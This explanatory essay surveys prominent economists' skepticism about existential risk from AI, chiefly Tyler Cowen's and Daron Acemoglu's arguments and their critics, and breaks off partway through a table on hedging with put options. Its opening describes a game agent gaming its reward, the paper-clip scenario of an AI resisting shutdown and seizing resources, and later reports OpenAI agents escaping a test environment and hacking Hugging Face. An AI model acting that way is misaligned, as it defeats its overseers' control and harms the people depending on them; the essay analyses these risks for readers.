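# Prominent economists' skepticism about existential risk from AI

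## What the economists were arguing against

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's ability to shape its own future. For decades, few people besides a small circle of computer scientists and philosophers discussed the idea. Since 2023, many of the people who build AI have publicly warned of it, and several prominent economists have responded that the warnings are mistaken, premature or impossible to assess. The best known of these economists, Tyler Cowen and Daron Acemoglu, are skeptical for largely different reasons.

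### The argument for existential risk

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The best-known version of the worry is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The steps below follow the outline in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025).

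1. AI systems become more capable than people. Developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, and set it to improving AI. Each generation designs a better one, faster than human engineers could. The process ends in superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work.

2. The aims of these systems may differ from ours. Developers train a system by rewarding something they can measure, and the system may learn to pursue the measure and ignore what the developers wanted. One agent, which earned rewards for points in a racing game, learned to go in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend.

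3. People lose control. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and commands more resources, so a capable system has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its final goal may be. In Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligence with the task of making paper clips takes resources from everything else, then fights the people who try to stop it. It is much smarter than they are, so it probably wins.

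4. The loss is permanent. People who have lost such a contest get no second attempt.

An AI could cause a catastrophe without malice. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, once wrote that a superintelligence was more likely to be one that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while using their resources for something else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reprints that passage and describes a slower route, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their coauthors call gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and other institutions without any single machine seizing power.

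All four steps have to hold, which helps explain why careful people's estimates differ so much. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets about 66% overall. At 60% per step the total is 13%, and at 30% it is under 1%. A skeptic therefore needs strong doubts about only one step.

### How seriously AI researchers take it

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led a large survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2024 survey, whose results came out in September 2026, covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or higher, and that 72% wanted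 the field to give safety research more priority. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, which counts against the suspicion, common among critics of the industry, that talk of extinction is a way to advertise a powerful product.

The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 participants, and its published data give a better sense of the spread. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the survey's most general question about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures that raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, which is hard to call a consensus. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, have given estimates roughly a tenth as high as those of specialists.

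It is hard to tell from the two medians whether the typical researcher became more worried between 2023 and 2024. The survey includes more than one version of the extinction question, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that changes in wording produce substantially different answers in such surveys.

Other critics object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how unsure they are. In June and July 2024, they instead asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. They invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious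 use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Of the respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits equaled or outweighed its risks.

These findings are compatible with Grace's because the two surveys measure different things. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10%, expect it decades from now if at all, and still name online fraud as today's biggest worry. Together, the surveys suggest that in mid-2024 many AI researchers gave extinction a probability that would be alarming in any other field, but few considered it their main concern. AI has improved a great deal since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

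### Cowen and Acemoglu

Tyler Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University, where he also leads the Mercatus Center, a research institute sympathetic to free markets. He reaches most of his readers outside academic journals. He and his colleague Alex Tabarrok have written *Marginal Revolution*, one of the most widely read economics blogs, since 2003. He also hosts a long-running interview podcast and has been a columnist for Bloomberg and The Free Press. His 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* argued that American innovation had slowed. Nearly everything he has written on existential risk is in posts, columns and interviews, so his case has no single authoritative version.

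Daron Acemoglu is an Institute Professor, the highest faculty rank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. He has also spent years studying how automation affects wages and employment. He publishes in leading journals and writes for general readers in newspaper articles, Project Syndicate columns and books such as *Power and Progress* (2023, with Johnson), a history of who has gained and lost from new technology.

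### From 2021 to the end of 2026

In July 2021, when few people outside the field had used a capable chatbot, Acemoglu argued in the *Washington Post* that the AI to fear was already here. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the debate became public within months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. That same month, Cowen posted his best-known essay on the subject, about why nobody can foresee what AI will do. In May hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google that year to warn about the technology.

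In 2024, Acemoglu published a forecast of modest productivity gains from AI. At the Paris AI summit in early 2025, governments shifted their attention from existential risk to other subjects. Brookings approved of the change because it considered AGI remote and other harms more urgent.

The mood changed again in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters dated the growth of public alarm from that event, in a report published by The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research.

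On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts. In one, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. That post had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later. Senior researchers backed him. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% with no date attached. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near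 term". These are the personal estimates of people who chose to speak up, so they are weaker evidence of the whole field's views than a survey would be. But company leaders took notice. By the end of the month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and Altman had agreed.

By October, about 8 in 10 American adults told pollsters it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Cowen and Acemoglu had at first disputed the fears of a minority, but by late 2026 they were arguing against something close to majority opinion.

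### Risk, equilibrium and discontinuity

Much of the economists' case rests on three ideas that economists use daily and other people seldom do.

The first comes from Frank Knight, an American economist who separated risk from uncertainty in his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. Under risk, people know the odds or can work them out from experience. A company that insures a million drivers cannot predict who will crash next year, but it knows roughly how many will and sets its prices accordingly. Under uncertainty, there are no such odds. A sixteen-year-old choosing a trade for the next forty years cannot look up how often that choice works out, because nobody has lived through those forty years. Under radical uncertainty, people cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone give them well-founded probabilities. If AI is radically uncertain in this sense, a researcher's estimate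 of "10%" is only an expression of a feeling. The usual reply is that people have to act anyway, and a government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the probability were low, even if nobody writes down a number.

An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by acting differently, given what everyone else does. Supermarket shoppers, for example, spread themselves over the checkout lines until all the lines move at about the same speed and switching is pointless. Economists trained to look for equilibrium distrust any story in which one party acts and nobody else responds, and many of them see the paper-clip story that way. But an equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it. *Pacing the Frontier* describes one in which each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

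A discontinuity is a sudden break from the past trend in AI capability or economic growth. Fast growth alone is not a discontinuity, although it can feel like one. Brookings borrows a thought experiment in which someone fills Lake Michigan by doubling the amount of water every eighteen months. After sixty years there is almost nothing to see. After eighty the water is forty feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. The rate of doubling never changed, but people on the shore would have had very little warning. So even if AI progress follows a smooth curve, society may not have time to adjust.

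### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who reject warnings that AI could cause human extinction may be claiming that AGI is far off, that it would be safe, or that nobody can know. None of these claims implies another, so each needs its own evidence.

The claim that AGI is far off is a forecast, and it may prove wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date by which surveyed AI researchers gave human-level AI an even chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. In a separate survey published in March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Brookings relied on that result in July 2025 to argue that plenty of time remained, adding that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier*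 a year later, employees wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. Even if the forecast is correct, it means only that any danger would come later.

Whether AGI would be safe is a separate question from when it will arrive, and depends on the machines and the society around them. One common argument that it would be safe is that AI is a tool, with only the purposes people give it. The weakness in this argument is that people can specify a purpose badly, as they did for the racing-game agent. Economists have stronger arguments, based on the gains from trade or on the reasons a powerful system might have to restrain itself.

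The third claim concerns the limits of knowledge. If nobody can assign odds to what AI will do, then Irving's 50% is unfounded, and so is any assurance that the true figure is close to zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a threat that is "*hard to conceive of*" need not be improbable. Anyone who concludes from "nobody can know" that there is no need to worry assumes the second claim without arguing for it.

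Acemoglu's argument mainly concerns the first claim, and Cowen's the third. Neither calls AI harmless. Acemoglu thinks it is already damaging workers and democracy and will do more damage on its present course. Cowen expects it to upend the settled world most of his readers grew up in, and does not promise that they will like the result.

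## Cowen's 2023 argument that nobody can foresee what AI will do

Cowen set out his view in a Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, on March 27, 2023, thirteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The post is short and contains no data. When The Free Press reprinted it that May, the editor told readers that AI, like fire and the printing press, "cannot and will not be stopped". Cowen does argue that, but only after arguing that nobody can foresee what AI will do.

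### The steps of the argument

Cowen did not number his steps. In order, they run roughly as follows.

1. The calm is ending. Most living Americans have known only physical safety under American dominance and an absence of radical technological change. Cowen calls this living in a bubble "outside of history". AI will end the technological calm, and conflict over Ukraine or Taiwan may end the rest.

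2. Nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do in the long run, or even the medium run. People at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had no real idea what would follow.

3. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore unlikely. Extinction is a "distant possibility", and so is any other future one might describe. The right attitude is "radical agnosticism".

4. Long argument breeds pessimism. It is easier to describe how a world ends than how it holds together, so people who keep reasoning about the future from a blank slate drift toward doom.

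5. Stasis is not on offer. If Americans wait, they may get a "more Chinese" version of the same problem. Cowen saw no hope of an international agreement when governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization.

6. AI offers large benefits. It makes intelligence cheap, may help against other existential risks, and could prolong American leadership.

7. So "we should take the plunge."

Cowen supports alignment research, which studies how to prevent misaligned AI, and has funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures. He also warned that AI would cause a lot of bad disruption, although he expected the good to outweigh it considerably.

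### What people foresaw about earlier technologies

Cowen is right that nobody in Gutenberg's workshop could have predicted the wars of religion or Mao's Red Book. But some people understood early what kind of effects a new technology would have. In 1487, thirty years before Luther published his theses, Pope Innocent VIII ordered printers to get the Church's approval for their books because he feared that presses would spread false doctrine. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees Celsius, though he thought this would take a very long time and that people would enjoy it. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, a committee of Chicago physicists under James Franck warned that a surprise attack with the bomb would set off an arms race.

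These people were roughly right about the mechanism but missed much else. Whether that is good enough depends on the question. A bookseller in 1487 needed to know which books would sell, while the Pope needed to know only that he might lose control of what people read. The forecast that people will lose control of superintelligent systems is closer to what the Pope needed, since it gives no date or details.

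Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied to Cowen's essay almost line by line. He argued that someone who watched early humans master fire could have predicted that they would spread, dominate the planet and destroy much of what other animals needed. The prediction is vague, but more detail would have been of little use to the other animals.

Cowen's record gives some reason for caution about claims that nobody can know what AI will do. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, recalls that in 2022 Cowen dismissed forecasts that AGI might come soon because nobody could predict such a thing. A year later Cowen was telling readers that AI would transform their lives. Aschenbrenner adds that the people who correctly expected fast progress were often the same people who now worried about control. This deserves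 some weight, but less than he gives it, because extending a curve of improving test scores does not show any skill at predicting how governments, companies and superintelligent machines will treat each other.

Cowen alludes to a more rigorous argument for unpredictability when he mentions the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that the growth of knowledge shapes history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Olle Häggström (2026) quotes the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's version, in which a Stone Age planner who could foresee the wheel would already know how to build one. Häggström likes the passage but rejects a similar argument from his colleague, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. She calls it baseless to expect machines smarter than people by 2030, since nobody can list the operations by which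 a machine would build a smarter machine. Häggström replies that this proves too much, and it would indeed rule out most forecasts of inventions, including some good ones. In 1961 nobody had a working design for a craft that could land people on the moon, but the engineers who expected one within the decade were right.

### Hayek and the pull toward pessimism

Cowen writes that when the arguing has gone on too long, "your inner Hayekian" has to take over and pull you away. Friedrich Hayek was an Austrian economist best known for his case against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a few local facts, such as which ship is about to sail half empty.

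Hayek's example was tin. Suppose a mine fails, or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price of tin goes up, so manufacturers use less of it, and some switch to substitutes. The price of the substitutes then rises too, and other people adjust to that. Hardly any of them know why tin became scarce, but the economy adapts anyway, in ways no planner could have written down beforehand.

This idea explains why Cowen distrusts long chains of reasoning about AI doom. Someone who can describe a machine escaping control still cannot list what thousands of security engineers, insurers, judges, soldiers and rival companies would do about it, because that knowledge is spread among them and some of it does not exist yet. Being unable to see how we would cope is therefore weak evidence that we would not. The biologist Paul Ehrlich made this mistake in 1968, when he predicted in *The Population Bomb*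 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Plant breeders and farmers raised yields, and famine on that scale never came.

But the order Hayek described depends on firms that guess wrong going bankrupt and others learning from them while the economy carries on. That process cannot correct a mistake that leaves nobody to learn from it. Prices also reflect only the costs somebody has to pay, and a company that puts everyone's life at risk pays for very little of that risk.

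In his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek argued that people who study complex systems can predict general patterns even when they cannot predict particular events. The claim that much more capable agents tend to get their way against less capable ones describes a general pattern. It may be false, but a follower of Hayek has no special reason to refuse to consider it.

Mowshowitz denies that worried people reason the way Cowen describes. He argues that creation has usually beaten destruction because human intelligence, the strongest force around, was working for human ends. He expects that to change once stronger intelligences work for other ends. This responds directly to the Hayekian argument, because the adjustments Hayek admired were all made by people who wanted to go on living.

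The bias may also run in the other direction. Cowen himself says that most people, after decades of calm, cannot truly imagine living through radical change. If so, people who have not argued about catastrophe may well underrate it.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The best-known reply is *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, "it'll be fine." Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by being unable to predict what would happen next. He then tries three ways to make Cowen's reasoning work.

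One approach is to start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, and none killed everyone, so the rate looks like zero. But Alexander says that a more intelligent human species has replaced the one before it about a dozen times, which makes the rate look like 100%. His list is shaky, because an ancestral species can evolve into its successor without being wiped out. Still, he shows that the answer depends on which cases are chosen, which is all he needs to show. The list of inventions also could never include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to add it.

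Another way to estimate the risk is to count scenarios, but nobody should believe the result, because it falls whenever someone thinks of another scenario. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or kill us. If the list has a hundred equally weighted scenarios and they kill us in one, the probability of death is 1%. If the list had two hundred, still with one in which they kill us, it would be 0.5%.

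Even if every scenario is unlikely, the conclusion does not follow. If there were fifty mutually exclusive futures, each with a probability of 2%, Cowen could truthfully call every one of them a distant possibility. But if ten of them ended in human extinction, whether through an engineered disease, a war between automated armies, or some other cause, the chance of extinction would be ten times 2%, or 20%.

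Cowen's appeal to radical uncertainty does have force against extreme forecasts, whether high or low. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 90% has to believe that 45 of the fifty futures end in extinction, which takes a great deal of confidence about a future nobody has seen. A forecast of 10% requires believing this of only five. Anyone who puts the chance below 2% has to be sure that none of the fifty is fatal, which also takes confidence. Cowen's argument does little to weaken Aschenbrenner's estimate of about 5% over twenty years.

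Cowen tends to criticize high estimates of the risk. In the posts collected in Marginal Revolution (2023), he demanded a published model from people who put the risk at 99%, 80% or "even 30 percent", and he has asked why they do not bet on doom in financial markets.

Those who defend high forecasts say they are not picking one story out of fifty. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict a single move but can predict who will win. Mowshowitz argues along these lines. He thinks systems smarter and faster than people would have reason to take control whatever their goals and however most of the details turn out, although he does not put the chance of doom at 99%. Cowen thinks doom requires a long chain of claims to hold, whereas Mowshowitz thinks it could come about in many ways. Being agnostic does not settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on whether capable systems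 would behave as Mowshowitz expects.

Alexander's last reading is that people should treat anything unproven as having no chance of being true. He recalls the doctors who said in early 2020 that there was "no evidence" the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the matter. He thinks a person who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance, and that anyone who gives another number must have a reason for it. This goes too far, because the figure depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which is the fault Alexander found with counting scenarios. Someone who knows nothing would give extinction 50% if the possible outcomes are "extinction" and "no extinction", but a third if they are "extinction", "prosperity" and "nothing much". Ignorance is therefore no reason to put the risk at 50%, or to think it small. Alexander's own estimate of 33% rests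 on other reasons.

Alexander quoted Cowen on unpredictability and then quoted the conclusion, but skipped the paragraphs in between, which are about stasis, benefits and China. According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that neither Alexander nor Mowshowitz had reasoned from history or addressed China. The complaint about China is fair to Alexander but not to Mowshowitz, who discussed China directly.

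### Why the plunge needs a judgment about outcomes

Someone who had no idea what AI would do would have no reason to prefer going ahead with it to holding back. Cowen prefers going ahead because he expects AI to do more good than bad, help with other threats to survival, and extend American power. These are predictions about the medium and long term, which he says nobody can make.

Cowen could reply that he is following a rule rather than making a forecast. Societies that welcome new technology have generally done better than those that resist it, so it is wise to welcome the next one without working out its effects. He comes close to saying this when he writes that anyone redoing history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat". Mowshowitz accepts the rule for nearly every invention of the past ten thousand years, and he was happy to see it applied to GPT-4. He makes an exception for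 systems that exceed human intelligence, because they would act on their own and not simply extend what people can do. Whether the rule covers such systems, as it covers fire and printing, depends on how they work, which Cowen wanted to avoid arguing about.

Some advocates of going ahead state the judgment explicitly, so readers can see what they would be accepting or rejecting. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate existential risk. Many readers will reject that premise, but a plunge requires one like it.

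Cowen anticipates the objection that people wouldn't board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answers that everyone is leaving the ground anyway. Mowshowitz replies that in that case he would work on the plane.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a well-developed theory of irreversible choices, and it tends to favor caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an early version in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build there next year, when it knows more about what the valley is worth, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

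Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Under the textbook rule, a firm should invest whenever a project is worth more than it costs. But if the firm can wait and cannot recover its money once spent, investing now also means giving up the chance to learn more first. In one of their standard examples, the firm should hold off until the project is worth twice what it costs.

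Suppose that launching a technology now brings either +100 or −100, at even odds, and that nobody can reverse the launch. The expected value is zero. Now suppose that waiting means losing 10 points but reveals which outcome is coming. If the news is good, you launch and gain 100. If it is bad, you don't launch and the result is zero. The average is 50, or 40 after subtracting the 10 points lost by waiting. Waiting is therefore better than launching now by 40 points, even though the technology is no safer on average.

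With these payoffs, waiting to find out more is the best choice not only at even odds but whenever the chance of a good outcome is between 10% and 90%. Acting at once is better above that range, and giving up altogether is better below it. An agnostic's estimate presumably falls within the range, so Cowen's premise of deep uncertainty, taken alone, counts against his conclusion.

Cowen can dispute several of the example's assumptions, however, including that waiting reveals the answer. In his column *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (April 3, 2023), he asks what proof would be enough to let AI development resume, and warns that the delay might never end once politicians became involved. He also argued that month that interest in AI safety depends on progress in AI. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives him some support, since it alarmed the public more than years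 of argument had, and people could not have learned from it if OpenAI had not built the agents.

Some of the most worried researchers also doubt that the answer will arrive in time. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects it only when it is too late. If that is right, a pause spent doing nothing achieves little. Aschenbrenner made a similar point in 2023 about a six-month pause, because he thought alignment research was too small and weak to benefit much from the time.

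Waiting may also destroy the option it is meant to preserve. The "jump" essay argues that investors' enthusiasm drives much of AI's progress and would be hard to revive, so a pause would probably bring on a long AI winter.

Even with these objections, waiting in the example is still better than plunging in if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the answer arrives and the project can still go ahead afterward. But if people learn about AI mainly by building it, the theory implies that waiting should mean building in stages, with tests between them and a real ability to stop. Aschenbrenner proposed something similar, a crash program of alignment research combined with independent audits that any model capable of catastrophic harm would have to pass before release.

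### Catastrophic tails

In the example above, the worst outcome is as bad as the best one is good, but extinction may not be matched by an equally good outcome. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, studied what follows when the worst outcomes have no obvious limit. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he considered how far temperatures would rise if carbon dioxide doubled. Scientists have a reasonable idea of the middle of the range but much less idea of the extremes, because they have never observed them and no limited set of data can rule them out.

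Whether extreme losses matter depends on how fast the probabilities fall as the harm grows. Suppose a loss of 10 has a one in ten chance. If each tenfold increase in harm is a hundred times less likely, a loss of 10 adds 1 to the expected total, a loss of 100 adds 0.1, and a loss of 1,000 adds 0.01. The sum settles at about 1.1, and planners can safely ignore the extremes. If each tenfold increase is only ten times less likely, every step adds 1, and the total keeps growing for as long as the losses do. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions the expected loss has no upper limit, so the cost of a climate policy depends less on the likely outcomes than on how society values the worst ones.

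Weitzman's model is awkward for Cowen, who treats deep uncertainty as a reason not to dwell on catastrophe. In the model, the same kind of uncertainty makes the tail of the probability distribution fat, which is the reason to pay for insurance.

Weitzman's argument has limits too. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, objected that the result depends on strong assumptions, including that people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which is not how they behave. Extinction also limits how much can be lost, and the answer then depends on where the analyst sets that limit. Other dangers have fat tails as well, and if advanced AI would help to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, as Cowen hopes, then delaying it also carries catastrophic risks. Weitzman's reasoning makes it hard to justify ignoring the danger from AI, but it doesn't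 settle whether to speed up or slow down its development.

### Rivals who will not wait

Cowen's main answer to all this is that we cannot choose to wait, because other people will go ahead. The theory allows for this, since Dixit and Pindyck recognized that a firm may be right to invest early if a competitor could take the market first. Adding a second player brings this competition into the earlier example. Whoever launches first wins the prize of 100, and if both launch together, each has a 50% chance of winning it. If there is a disaster, both lose 100, whoever caused it. If both wait and the news is good, they launch together. Your average results are then as follows.

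| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 15 | −60 |
| You go ahead | 0 | −25 |

Each side does better by doing what its rival does. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both rush, and both players prefer the first. With these numbers, waiting makes sense only if you put the chance that the rival will rush below 30%. Cowen's pessimism about China amounts to an estimate of that chance, and if the estimate is right, his advice follows. But the estimate can also be self-fulfilling, since each side rushes because it expects the other to. Mowshowitz made this complaint in 2023. He added that if an American race to AGI carried a 50% chance of extinction and a Chinese one 75%, it might be right to race, but nobody should then pretend that the 50% was undefined and therefore close to zero.

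Cowen also thinks that efforts to slow AI tend to backfire. In the April 2023 posts on Marginal Revolution, he called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists. He quoted members of the AI safety community who believed that their ideas had played a large part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also predicted that the more people talked about doom, the more control over AI would pass to national security officials, who think in terms of rivals and are unlikely to slow down. The history of the three companies is good evidence for his general view that nobody controls the effects of a big idea. It is also a reason for humility about the effects of urging everyone to go ahead with AI, as Cowen does.

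His 2026 statements reach the same conclusion but rely more on rivalry and momentum. In February, he said in The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026) that the smartest AI systems are Western in outlook, and that if everyone uses them this is "arguably the biggest soft power win in all of human history". On March 15, The Free Press published his essay "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". According to its summary, governments find it tempting to put the brakes on AI, but "our enemies won't". He also argued there against nationalizing AI because private companies had built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software, according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). In May, he returned to his point about a calm period ending. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an audience none of them was old enough to have lived through a technological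 revolution, unlike his grandmother, who was born in 1905 and saw the arrival of cars, airplanes, radio and television.

Then in August a friend asked Cowen what could stop AI or slow it significantly. "Not much," he answered in another essay for The Free Press. He conceded that AI might be a financial bubble and that one or more of the big companies might go bankrupt. Situational Awareness, an AI hedge fund founded by Aschenbrenner, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks. But Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and Cowen sees "a clear path for further progress" in AI and expects its foundations to outlast a crash in the same way.

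That forecast is confident for someone who recommends radical agnosticism. Cowen can reply that he always allowed for short-term prediction. But if people can see far enough ahead to know that AI will keep improving and that little will slow it, they can also begin to ask what the improved systems will do.

In 2026, the evidence on whether rivals would refuse to wait was mixed. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that a moratorium would need every government and every computer firm to comply, and that some of them do not want one. This is a strong objection to a permanent worldwide ban, but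 a weaker one to a slower pace among the few companies at the front, which would need only to keep their lead.

By September, some of those companies' own leaders wanted a slowdown, as Day (2026) reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, agreed in a column that The Irish Times reprinted as *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026). He granted that slowing innovation would be hard in practice and in politics, but still thought it right. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) rejects the idea of a race because that idea treats a technology that could make many countries richer as a contest that only one can win.

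Whether a government goes ahead or waits depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. The economist Noah Smith came closest to this point in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), where he argued that skeptics and China need to become "properly scared". The table above assumes that both players see an even chance of disaster. A government that sees almost no chance will go ahead whatever the other side does or promises, but one that takes the danger seriously has its own reason to wait, because it would not survive a disaster.

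## Cowen's challenge to bet on doom in financial markets

Cowen thinks the way to tell how scared people really are is to look at their investments. Anyone who expects a catastrophe should expect share prices to fall at some point along the way, and should own something that gains value when they do. The most direct choice is a short position, in which an investor borrows a share, sells it for, say, $100, buys it back for $40 after a crash, returns it and keeps $60. If the price rises to $300 instead, the investor loses $200, and the potential loss has no limit because the price can keep rising.

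Cowen issued the challenge in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024). Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. Cowen praised them for mastering one unfamiliar subject after another, often well enough to out-argue the experts, but wrote that he had never met one who understood finance that well. When he asked whether they had thought about shorting the market, they gave replies he called "first-order wrong", meaning quick answers that end the conversation even if a better defense exists. He listed ten of these replies and left readers to work out what was wrong with them.

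### The replies

Several of the objections are easy to answer. Cowen responds to "Why should I have to gamble?" by saying that a short position is a hedge for a person with these views, like fire insurance. People who say they aren't buying stocks still have jobs, homes and pensions that a crash would hurt. The question "Did the stock market predict Hitler and WWII?" supports the case for betting, because if investors tend to miss catastrophes, protection is cheap for anyone who sees one coming.

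Other replies to the challenge are better than Cowen allows. Nobody could collect on the bet if the world ended suddenly, and money would be of little use if the end were near. Nobody knows when a crash would come, so a short seller could go bankrupt first. Some people who feared AI had also made a lot of money by buying shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The strength of these replies depends on how the catastrophe would unfold.

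In 2026 the journalist Tom Chivers combined two of these objections. He thought shorting was a terrible idea because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, and pointless in the less likely case that AI killed everyone. Cowen replied that August in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He suggested that worriers stay invested in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which give the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. He recommended options that are far "out of the money", meaning that the fixed price is well below today's. These cost little and pay only after a severe fall. Cowen argued that many and perhaps almost all of the bad scenarios have "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe", when the owner could cash in long before everyone dies. An owner who turns out to be wrong about AI loses what the options cost, like the premium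 on an unused insurance policy.

This is a smaller demand than the one in the 2024 post. Cowen now says he would hardly ever go net short (hold a portfolio that gains overall when prices fall), so he has accepted half of Chivers's point. But his accusation is harsher, because he suspects that worriers don't buy the puts because they sense, deep down, that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

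### One hedge, three futures

Suppose an investor has $500,000 in a fund that tracks the whole stock market. Each year she spends $5,000, Cowen's lower figure, on one-year puts that let her sell at 30% below the current price. If the puts cost $1 for every $100 of shares they protect, a plausible price in calm times, $5,000 covers the whole fund. Trouble arrives at the end of the fifth year, after she has spent $25,000. Leaving out dividends and interest, she ends up with the following.

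| What happens | Shares alone | Shares and puts |
|---|---|---|
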